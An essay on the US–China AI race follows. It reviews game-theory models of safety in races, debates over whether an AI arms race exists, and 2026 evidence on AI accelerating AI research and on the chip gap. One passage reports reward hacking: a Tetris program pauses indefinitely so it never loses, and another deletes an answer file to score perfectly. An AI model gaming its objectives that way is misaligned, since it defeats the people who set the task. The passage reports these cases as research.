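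Bostrom also wrote that a big lead makes it easier for one small group to take all the benefits of advanced AI, a risk Elon Musk had given as a reason for founding OpenAI. Bostrom distinguished between the control problem, of getting an AI to do what its designers intend, and the political problem, of getting powerful people to use it for the common good. A large lead helps with the control problem but may make the political problem worse. If progress is fast, a lead long enough for six months of safety work might also be long enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom did not think that a large number of competing AIs would be safe either, since developers who share code could all end up with the same flaw.

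People in Washington have used the claim to argue for a bigger American lead, but in the formula safety depends on enmity as well as the lead. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead at an enmity of 0.5, so its safety is 0.4. If it then takes hostile measures that increase its lead to 0.3 but raise enmity to 0.9, its safety falls to 0.33. These numbers are invented too, but anyone who wants a bigger lead for the sake of safety has to consider how the rival will react.

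Using the model this way has other problems. A leader can base its caution on its lead only if it knows how large the lead is, and in the version with private knowledge it doesn't. The model also lets a leader use its lead only to be careful, whereas a real government might use it to build weapons or get further ahead. And the argument doesn't settle which country should lead, so a Chinese official could use it as easily as an American one.

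### What the 2013 model leaves out

The teams in the model choose once and race to a fixed finish. They cannot learn as they go, react to one another's progress, negotiate or decide not to build the AI. Unlike states, they also cannot spy on a rival, cut off its supplies or bomb its laboratories. The model assumes that a team can always make its AI completely safe by giving up one point, but there may be no known way to make such an AI safe.

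The percentages are therefore not forecasts, and Armstrong and colleagues themselves called the model simple. The model is more useful for showing which changes raise or lower the risk, though some of these effects depend on assumptions that later researchers dropped.

### Adding luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced the teams with two states and let luck affect the result. A higher score makes a state more likely to win, by an amount that depends on a number they call decisiveness. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 52 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1, about 73 per cent if it is 10, and almost always if it is 100. The 2013 model is the extreme case, in which even the smallest lead always wins.

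Risk usually rises with decisiveness, because states gain little from cutting corners if luck will decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that the information hazard exists only in highly decisive races. In less decisive races, it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities, because those with very different capabilities learn this and compete less. In one example with high enmity, the hazard appeared at a decisiveness of 6.

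The amount of luck left in AI research would therefore partly determine whether the United States and China should show each other how good their AI is, but nobody has measured it. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that luck matters less when a new technology is an improved version of an old one. If AI improves mostly through more spending on a known method, the race would be decisive, and openness about capabilities would be riskier.

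They also considered a race in which the loser can cause a disaster too, for instance by testing its own version. Each state's safety then depends partly on its rival's precautions, so it gains less from its own precautions and takes fewer. The 2013 model assumes that only the winner is dangerous, so it may be too optimistic about such races.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated their results with Cold War history. In 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping that the Americans would give up. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40, while the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Americans might have competed less if Khrushchev had been able to prove his boast.

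This is hard to believe, because the Soviet Union proved itself in space by launching Sputnik in 1957, and the Americans sped up. The paper's explanation is that the two countries were close in satellite technology, and the United States did launch a satellite four months later. But it is easy to fit a theory to a few cases after the event. Both cases are also more about how hard the countries competed than about accidents that could have harmed everybody.

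The atomic bomb is a better example of a shared danger. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and end life on Earth. His colleagues showed that this was very unlikely, but some still worried until the first test, in July 1945. They carried on partly because they feared a German bomb. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have "done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail. But Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so racing is a better explanation for why the project began than for why nobody stopped it.

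### Laggards who gamble, and leaders who share

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which states learn as they go and decide when to use the technology they have. A state can use a powerful version before it understands the dangers, use a weaker and safer version, or wait.

Stafford and colleagues found that a close race can be either safer or more dangerous than an uneven one. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is very weak, the state behind holds back unless it catches up. A wide gap is then safer, as in the 2013 model. But if the states are very hostile and the one behind is fairly capable, it gambles on a risky version of the technology because it has no other way to win, and the danger falls if it draws level. They compared this to a running race, in which runners who are level have little reason to cheat and those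 far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind the leaders may win by cutting a corner.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a bigger lead for the sake of safety. American officials who describe China as both capable and hostile are describing the conditions under which a moderate lead can be more dangerous than none. A very large lead would be safe again in this model, but the leader has to pass through the dangerous range to reach it.

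Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because states may start using a version they would otherwise have left alone, just as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. Beyond a certain point, further safety improvements reduce the risk. States reach that point sooner when they are more hostile, because they were already willing to be reckless.

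In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) looked for an agreement that could stop a race. They objected that models with a known finish cannot be used to test whether the threat of a new race could hold such an agreement together. In their own model, the leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard gives up the most dangerous research. Payments would work less well, because a leader that was far enough ahead would have no reason to keep paying, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard strong enough to start racing again if the leader stops sharing.

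When the rewards for being first are high, this works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager compared it to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries that promise not to build nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have. But Stafford and Trager acknowledged that allies' promises of protection also kept the number down, and that critics think the civilian help spread knowledge about weapons.

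The comparison with nuclear power may be too hopeful for another reason. In the podcast interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe pointed out that it is fairly easy to say which parts of the nuclear industry are dangerous, whereas an AI system built for a harmless task can often do a harmful one. A leader in AI might therefore have little to share that was both valuable and safe. Both 2022 papers are preliminary drafts, and they show what could happen under their assumptions, not how often it happens.

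### Allan Dafoe's questions about racing

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, led the Centre for the Governance of AI at Bostrom's institute. His *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), published the month before Lee's book, is a long list of questions for other researchers. Dafoe asked them to imagine a laboratory that expects to develop superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, in fields such as hacking, persuasion and military strategy. In this scenario, nobody knows which ability will come first or how to make it safe. He wanted people to work out beforehand what the laboratory and its government should do.

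He thought this might not be far off. He cited a survey in which the typical AI expert gave about a 10 per cent chance that machines would be better than people at every task within ten years, and 25 per cent within twenty. He warned that the experts had no record of forecasting well.

Dafoe defined a technology race by its "large gains from relative advantage", so whether AI is a race depends on how much countries gain from being ahead, whatever politicians call it. Where those gains are large, he expected competitors to give up other things they value to get ahead, including safety, transparency and democracy.

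He then called it plausible and important that races are more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, but asked, "is this a robust conclusion?" He cited the 2013 model, and also a 2004 model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which competition is fiercest when the competitors are far apart. If close races are more dangerous, he wrote, it would "arguably" be better for the leaders to stop their capabilities from spreading. Four years later, he, Stafford and Trager concluded in their draft that whether close races are more dangerous depends on the circumstances.

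Later writers were less careful to leave such questions open. Dafoe wrote that advanced AI "could convey extreme power and wealth to its possessors". But in 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". Several AGI scenarios of those years also relied on the idea that a lead gives developers time for safety.

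In the podcast, Dafoe warned that a race can start from a misunderstanding. If one government thinks another sees AI as strategic, it has to worry about what the other will do, even if it doesn't see AI that way itself. His example was Putin's remark to schoolchildren about ruling the world, which Dafoe thought was improvised. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh also warned that year that talk of a race could be dangerous. The warning didn't reach everyone in the field, since Emery-Xu and colleagues later quoted Putin's remark as a statement about "military uses of AI".

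### War, and who controls the laboratories

Dafoe listed war between great powers as a danger separate from AI escaping control. If AI made a first strike more effective or shifted power very quickly, a state might be tempted into a preventive war, one it starts because it expects to be weaker later. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that even the AI of 2018, with more sensors and computing power, might find most of the submarines and mobile launchers that countries rely on to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government about to lose that ability might use its weapons first.

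The other danger is that events move too fast for people to handle and lead to a war nobody intends. The leaders in *2034* misjudge one another even with days or weeks to think, and Dafoe worried that AI could make crises more complicated and take away that time.

The risk of preventive war also complicates the claim that a lead improves safety. A larger lead gives the leader more time to be careful, but it gives the other side a stronger reason to attack before it is too late. None of the models above includes the option to attack. Someone mainly worried about losing control of AI will want the leader to be far ahead, while someone mainly worried about nuclear war may prefer the two sides to stay close.

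Dafoe thought governments might try to take control of AI research if they came to see it as a vital military or economic asset. Most basic research was still public in 2018. He asked when a state should step in, what legal powers it would use, how companies and scientists would respond, and how likely governments were to securitise AI research before it produced anything transformative. He gave no answers, but one possibility is Christiano's guess that a state would seize a company that became too powerful. If states did take over, their race would have fewer competitors than a race between companies, which is safer in most versions of the 2013 model, but probably more enmity, which is less safe.

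### Dafoe's conditions for cooperation

Dafoe suggested six conditions that would make states more likely to cooperate on powerful AI:

1. Both sides see a lot to gain from an agreement, or a lot to fear without one.
2. They already trust each other.
3. They agree on what a deal should look like.
4. Everybody can check quickly and easily whether the others are complying.
5. A side that keeps its promise does not lose much if the other cheats, for instance because it would take the cheat a long time to get ahead.
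6. Neither side has much else to gain from cheating.

He thought AI did worse than other fields on the last four, though technical inventions might make checking easier and limit the harm from being cheated. AI could do better on the first if governments came to believe that an unrestricted race might kill everybody. On trust, he wrote that China and the West had "a relatively cooperative relationship" compared with the opponents in earlier arms races. That was already generous in August 2018, given President Trump's trade war, which the same document mentions.

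Dafoe also described four kinds of international agency, in order of how much power states would have to give up:

- **Standards:** the agency sets safety rules, so that everybody knows what counts as complying.
- **Inspection:** it also checks compliance and rules on violations, after which member states can impose sanctions. His models were the World Trade Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency.
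- **Enforcement:** it has enough power to make states comply.
- **Ownership:** it controls the dangerous technology itself and has a monopoly on developing it.

Dafoe thought the first was almost certainly feasible and worth trying. The last comes from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's dangerous nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. In the podcast, Dafoe largely blamed Stalin for the rejection and said it was not a clean test of whether international control could work. An agency strong enough to stop the great powers from racing would also tempt people to seize control of it, and Dafoe asked how anybody could keep it from becoming a tyranny.

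He also considered how a race might end without an agreement. He asked whether one side could build a winning coalition, or "stabilise" the world by itself without causing a catastrophe. To do that, it would need something close to a decisive strategic advantage, and a rival that saw it getting close would have a very strong motive to start a preventive war.

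## The case that there was no single AI race

Dafoe's definition of a technology race leaves open whether AI is one. Between 2017 and 2023, a number of researchers, several of them in Washington and Cambridge, thought the race frame was mistaken. They agreed that the United States and China were rivals, but doubted that the rivalry had a single prize, that coming second was the main danger, and that talk of a race was harmless. A reader can accept any one of these objections and reject the others.

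### Many contests and no finish line

In Foreign Policy's *The Algorithms of August* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz predicted that an AI arms race was coming, but he expected "many AI arms races" rather than a single contest between the United States and China. He thought countries and some armed groups would develop or borrow algorithms for particular tasks. Companies, not governments, were the main investors. In 2016 they put $15 billion to $23 billion into AI in North America, more than ten times what the US government spent on unclassified AI programmes. Horowitz thought that countries such as Canada, France and Singapore could also make major advances.

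AI is a general-purpose technology, so it has no clear point of completion, unlike building an atomic bomb or landing on the Moon, and a country can lead in one use of it while trailing in another. Lee's scores for 2018 put China ahead in perception AI and far behind in business AI. Any overall ranking therefore depends on how much weight each use is given.

Elsa Kania, one of the translators of China's 2017 plan, made a similar case in the Defense One article *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race*. She wrote that AI was neither a weapon nor a single technology, and that job losses from automation might destabilise countries more than AI weapons would. She also stressed how much American and Chinese researchers and companies worked together. Kania had taken the Chinese plan's ambitions more literally than her fellow translators, which suggests that a writer could reject the arms-race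 label without thinking China harmless.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the think tank CNAS, checked the label "arms race" against a definition from political science. Under that definition, two rivals' military budgets grow by more than 10 per cent a year, rather than the normal 4 or 5 per cent, because each is reacting to the other. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Even doubling that sum within a year would have increased its whole budget by less than 1 per cent.

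Scharre was right about the definition, but a test based on spending cannot show that a technology is unimportant, since cheap software might change a war as much as an expensive ship. Others kept using the label. The National Interest's *Explained* endorsed the political scientist Graham Allison's view that AI was at the centre of a superpower arms race. Allison drew heavily on Lee's book, although Lee had rejected the comparison with weapons.

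Scharre also gave the best evidence against making too much of the comparison with electricity. Industrialization had no finish line either, but the countries that industrialized early did extremely well, while China and India lost a great deal by being late. In 1790 China produced roughly a third of the world's manufactured goods, and Europe and India produced about a quarter each. By 1900 Europe's share was 62 per cent, China's was 6 per cent and India's was less than 2 per cent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land. Scharre therefore thought that countries might well be in a technology race over AI, though not in an arms race.

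### Jeffrey Ding on spreading a technology

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who had co-written *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, built a theory on the difference between inventing machines first and using them widely. Europe grew rich by using them widely. Ding set out the theory in works including the article *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023) and the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024).

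Ding argued that a general-purpose technology can change the ranking of great powers because it makes many industries more productive, though this takes decades. The country that spreads the technology furthest gains the most, and to do so it needs large numbers of competent engineers more than a few brilliant inventors. He rejected the view that a country rises by inventing the key products of a new industry and collecting the profits until others catch up, because he thought those profits were too small and too brief to change the ranking.

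One of his cases is the rise of the United States between about 1870 and 1914. Germany did best in the most scientific of the new industries. By 1914 its companies made nearly 90 percent of the world's synthetic dyes, and its universities trained many of the leading chemists. If economic leadership went to the country that dominated new industries, Germany should have gained it.

The United States did instead, and Ding attributes this to machine tools, which cut metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts. Gun makers were among the first to use them. With small changes, the same kinds of lathe and milling machine could make parts for sewing machines, then bicycles, then cars, so each industry learned from the one before.

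Britain had pioneered many of these tools, and Germany was stronger in science. But American technical colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and manufacturers agreed on standard sizes for features such as screw threads, so parts and tools from different factories worked together. By the early 20th century, American factories had about twice as much machine power per worker as British or German ones.

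The case fits the theory, but other things also favoured American machinery. Labour was expensive in the United States, so a machine saved its owner more money, and the home market was enormous. The leading economic power has changed so rarely that Ding has few cases to test his theory on.

Ding and Lee both thought that using AI widely would matter more than discovering it first. But Lee thought implementation was China's strength, while Ding thought China was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy. Lee gave China a low score in business AI, which depends on ordinary banks and hospitals using it, and that score fits Ding's view better than Lee's.

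In *National Power After AI* (2021), Matthew Daniels and Ben Chang agreed that organisation matters as much as invention, and added that a new technology changes which national strengths count. Railways, for example, made steel more valuable to the countries that could produce it. Daniels and Chang therefore objected to the idea of a "broad race" won by the side that uses the most AI soonest. That idea also leaves out the accidents and new weaknesses that come with adopting AI in the wrong places.

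### Unsafe systems and haste

In *Killer Apps*, Scharre (2019) considered accidents like these a greater danger than falling behind. He accepted that the leading country would gain economic and military advantages, and that it was reasonable to invest more when a rival might win. But he thought the AI of the time was unreliable enough to hurt the winner as well.

He gave examples of programs that behaved in ways their makers had not expected. One that played Tetris paused the game just before the last block fell, so it never lost. Another got a perfect score by deleting the file that contained the answers. Researchers put a few small black and white squares on a stop sign, and a neural network classified it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign.

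Scharre then imagined a government with an AI system that could break into an enemy's networks unnoticed. The first government to use such a system would gain a great deal. If it feared that its enemy was building one too, it might cut testing short, even if the enemy had no such system. This resembles the 2013 model of teams that skimp on safety, but Scharre's argument did not require superintelligence, and he told readers not to worry about a robot uprising.

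His best historical example, from the 2021 article, is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. In April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 American servicemembers. The example shows that armed forces will skip tests, but the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. It therefore also suggests that armed forces would still field systems too early if everybody stopped talking about a race.

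The commissioners could reply that the military competition was real and that losing it would be dangerous too. Kania described projects already under way in 2018. The Pentagon was using algorithms against the Islamic State group, China was working on swarms and on software to help submarine commanders make decisions, and Russia wanted smarter missiles. If one side's weapons react in milliseconds, thorough testing won't protect an opponent whose defences still depend on a human decision.

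Scharre took this seriously, quoting Robert Work's question about how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines could decide faster, "even if they're bad". He called the situation a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. Each country might automate more to keep up until nobody could control the pace of a war. Financial markets already have a version of this problem, since programs trade in milliseconds and prices sometimes collapse suddenly, but war has no equivalent of the regulators who can halt trading.

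Scharre wanted the United States to test its systems properly, fund safety research and encourage rivals to do the same, but he did not ask it to stop competing. He praised the security commission for recommending better testing, and he and the commissioners agreed more than their language suggests. His advice would be hard to follow if a proper test took a year and the government believed its rival was six months behind.

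### The hazard of race talk

Scharre also wanted officials to play down the idea of an arms race, because talking about one can help cause it. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge had already written a paper about this risk in November 2017, four months after the Chinese plan came out.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separated the risks of talking about a race from the risks of running one. Even if nobody is racing, talk of a race can make cooperation harder, crowd out careful discussion of what AI should be for, and lead a government to start racing. An actual race could also lead competitors to skimp on safety and oversight, and it raises the risk of conflict. They also worried that the winner might hold too much power.

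Distinguishing talk of a race from an actual race is useful because the remedies differ. Officials can change how they talk, but that is unlikely to slow companies and armies that are already racing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the talk partly reflected real changes, since industry research groups were competing for scarce talent and China had announced its ambition to lead.

Some writers suggested other ways to describe AI development. Governments could present it as a shared priority for everyone's benefit, or as a tool for working together on global problems. They could also emphasise responsible development, which might make countries less suspicious of one another. But a government that intends to race can use the same words. Scharre's suggestion of "costly signals" is more convincing, because a country that spends real money on safety research and testing gives its rivals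 some reason to believe it cares about safety.

Another fair reply is that naming a rivalry does not create it. The United States and China were at odds over Taiwan and the South China Sea long before anybody compared AI to Sputnik. *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (Meserole, 2018) described how AI might set off a new security dilemma of the kind that worried Scharre. Such a dilemma depends on what each country fears the other can do, and it could arise without anyone using the word "race".

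The Cold War missile gap offers some support to both sides. The United States built missiles in response to a nonexistent Soviet lead, but Americans believed in that lead partly because the Soviet Union was already a nuclear-armed enemy. This suggests that race talk can speed up and misdirect a rivalry, but probably cannot start one between countries that have no quarrel. The sceptics had not won the argument by 2023, when *Recalibrating assumptions on AI* (Holland Michel, 2023) listed the idea that AI development is a race among assumptions that had become entrenched without evidence. Ó hÉigeartaigh was still writing about that idea in 2025 and 2026.

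### How long earlier leads lasted

Much of this dispute, like the commissioners' case for urgency, depends on how long a lead lasts. Skipping tests to gain a lead would be foolish if it lasted a few months, but less obviously foolish if it lasted several decades.

In CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Horowitz, Kania, Scharre and Gregory Allen found that some countries' leads in earlier technologies lasted and others did not. Other countries took decades to close the gap that Britain opened in the Industrial Revolution, and decades to master the stealth and satellite guidance that the United States developed late in the Cold War. The French invented exploding shells, but the British and others adopted them faster and used them better.

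The aircraft carrier is an even clearer example. Britain invented it, but the Royal Navy, which led the world in battleships, at first saw carriers as a way to spot targets for them. The United States and Japan realised that a carrier was a floating airfield, and within a generation the battleship had lost its centuries-old dominance of naval warfare.

According to the CNAS report, a lead depends partly on how hard the technology is to copy, and partly on whether the leader is willing to reorganise around it. Training an advanced AI system takes a great deal of specialised hardware, but the finished product is software that far more people can run. In 2018 researchers also published much of their work and gave away many trained models. A country's lead in building AI could therefore last much longer than its lead in using it.

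### AI that speeds up AI research

A small lead in AI might grow because AI, unlike the steam engine, can increasingly help to design better versions of itself.

Suppose two laboratories improve at the same speed, with one six months behind the other, and the leader's AI then doubles the leader's speed. If the follower's speed never changes, the gap in capability triples within a year. If the follower gets the same boost when it reaches the level at which the leader got it, six months later, it stays six months behind. The gap in capability still doubles, because those six months now contain twice as much progress. These numbers are invented, but they show that a follower can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability grows.

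The most direct evidence of such a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

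Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the pace of improvement on an index Anthropic uses to measure capability had risen by a factor of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reported that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models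 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, pointed out that AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than two times. Her reasoning, in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, has three steps:

1. Capability grows through better methods and through more computing power in training. If each contributes one unit of progress a year and only methods speed up, methods have to contribute three units for the total to rise from two to four. Cotra put the increase at roughly 2.5 to 3 times, then widened the range to between two and three because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
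2. Better methods require both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power does not increase, progress rises with the square root of labour. Finding methods two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra raised her estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12.

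Cotra thought a naive extrapolation pointed to superintelligence within a year, but her model also includes forces that could slow progress. Ten times the labour produces only about three times the progress if experiments do not get more computing power. Later discoveries also take more work than earlier ones, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, may be another reason for faster progress. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found an acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to these models. Reasoning was a new method rather than a feedback loop, and it spread quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek published a comparable one four months later. But METR's baseline runs to October 2025 and already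 includes early reasoning models, so they are a poor explanation for a further acceleration after that.

METR's assessment is good evidence that AI is speeding up research at one leading company. It is much weaker evidence about whether a lead lasts, because METR mainly compared Anthropic with its own past. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence "could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, part of its lead is information that rivals could use as soon as they learned it, and a leak or a departing employee could pass it on.

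### Evidence that would settle it

| What to measure | If leads last or grow | If AI spreads quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Followers' delay behind the leader | Grows | Stays short or shrinks |
| Speed-up of research at other companies | Much smaller, or much later | Similar within months |
| Research speed-up from openly published models | Small | Nearly as large as the leader's |
| National economic and military gains | Go mainly to the country with the best models | Go mainly to the countries that use AI most widely |

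The first comparison needs data on models that companies have not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that people looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that its rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. They could not defend that argument once they included the internal models. The gap between American and Chinese public models could likewise stay the same while the gap between internal models grew.

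For the second, somebody would have to repeat METR's work at several companies, preferably including a Chinese one. METR's one relevant figure is its estimate of the acceleration, which fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The drop could mean that other companies had sped up less, so that Anthropic was pulling away. According to METR, it could also mean that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tuned its models to benchmarks less than others did.

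The third would show whether a follower can get most of the benefit without the best model. If it can, every openly published model helps followers do research too. If the benefit comes mainly from the newest internal systems, or from enough computing power to run many of them, publication will help followers much less.

The last comparison is the closest to Ding's theory, and it would take the longest. A laboratory could stay ahead for years without making its country richer or stronger than its rivals, let alone giving it a decisive strategic advantage. Ding's cases took decades because people had to learn new skills and rebuild factories around new machines. AI could shorten that process if it can do much of the engineering itself, but it might then do the same for any country with access to it.

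## What decides who leads: data, talent or chips

Lee thought consumer data and many competent engineers would decide which country led in AI. The US security commission called for talent, hardware and research money together, though Schmidt and Work called "the rare talent to make AI breakthroughs" the holy grail of the competition. China was already in the stronger position in 2018 by Lee's criteria, but by the commission's, the leader depended on how much weight each input got. Jeffrey Ding had tried to weigh the inputs before Lee's book appeared.

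### Ding's index

In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) split AI development into four drivers: hardware, data, research and the commercial AI sector. For each driver, he found one or more figures for a country's share of the world total. He averaged these within each driver, then averaged the four drivers with equal weight to get an AI Potential Index. A score of 100 would mean one country controlled all the world's AI.

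| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chip production; funding for makers of reprogrammable chips | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies; investment in them; funding for start-ups | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| **Index** | **Average of the four** | **17** | **33** |

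China came out with about half of America's potential and led only in data. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, had argued that data mattered so much that this lead would outweigh everything else. Ding used the index to test the claim. China was 14.5 points ahead on data and 76.1 points behind on the other three drivers combined, so data would have to count about five times as much as each of the others for the two countries to draw level. (Ding's own wording was "over four times".)

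Lee thought China had a tenfold advantage in data, whereas Ding's figures make it less than fourfold. With a tenfold advantage, Lee's conclusion would look reasonable, because it would require data to count only about one and a half times as much as each other driver. But that advantage would give China 55 per cent of the world's data if the American share stayed at 5.5 per cent, while the president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences expected China to have 20 per cent by 2020.

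Ding called the index a first cut, and some of his figures were shaky. He acknowledged that the number of phone users is a poor measure of data, because American companies collect data from people worldwide. China's share of funding for AI start-ups had jumped from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017, so a different year would have given a different score. He also had two estimates of Chinese companies' share of the world's total investment in AI companies, 6.6 and 33 per cent, and used the lower one. The higher one would have raised China's index only to 19 and left the American index at 33, so the United States would still have led.

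The averaging is a bigger problem, because it lets a country make up for missing chips with more phone users, which no laboratory can do. Ding reports that China's factories met less than 13 per cent of its demand for chips. None of its ten leading chip companies specialised in graphics processing units (GPUs), the type best suited to training AI, compared with four of the top ten American companies. This dependence was tolerable in 2018 because Chinese companies could buy American GPUs.

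### What language models did to the data argument

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns mostly from text rather than from the app data Lee had in mind. Much of that text is on public websites, so a company in Beijing can collect nearly the same pages as one in San Francisco. The data advantage Lee described was real for the AI he was writing about, but large language models became the most important AI of the next few years.

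Ding had noted that future algorithms might need less ready-made data. If data is left out of his index, China scores 16 and the United States 42, so China's potential falls from about half of America's to about two fifths.

When companies all have similar training text, differences in their computing power (compute) matter more. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number of GPUs used to train GPT-4 in 2023 at about 25,000 and cites experts who think the number could reach millions by 2030. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but held that America's real advantage was its total compute, which would also determine how far AI could change the economy.

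But more compute does not guarantee a better model. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used nearly 90 times as much compute to train Grok 3 as DeepSeek used to train R1. Yet the two models, both released in early 2025, have almost the same score on Epoch's index of capabilities. This is partly because R1 was a reasoning model, and a company with clever researchers could adopt that method without buying more chips.

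Chips can be a tighter limit once a model is finished and people want to use it. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, is partly a way to cope with a shortage of chips, and Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights so that other organisations could run the model on their own machines.

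### How many months behind

The usual way to compare the two countries' models is to ask how long ago an American model matched today's best Chinese one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used this method for open-weight models. He took each model's score on a fixed index of benchmarks and found the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored as high.

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by the same measure. China was about three months behind the United States overall, but about three months ahead in models that anyone can download.

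Other estimates of the gap are longer. Using data to about the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. In a later comparison, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models of 2026 an average of four months behind the best closed ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

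These figures conflict less than they appear to. Raschka measured the strongest Chinese open model of the autumn, while CAISI used different tests on another company's model in the spring. The choice of tests matters a great deal, because an old test that all the newest models pass can hide a real gap between them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era of AI, so it is a mistake to judge several years of models with one fixed set.

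A gap in scores also gives a different impression from a gap in time. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's AI Index for that year, put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, which many readers would call a tie. On Raschka's index, Kimi scored 337, about 8 per cent below the 368 of the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2. An 8 per cent gap may make no difference to someone drafting letters but a large difference to someone looking for flaws in a bank's software.

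These comparisons all use publicly available models. Raschka noted that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If American companies hold back more of their best work than Chinese companies do, the true gap is longer. A gap of three to eight months is a fair reading of the public evidence for 2026.

### Chips and the Horinger site

The gap in hardware is much larger. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, built one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated in November that the site had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

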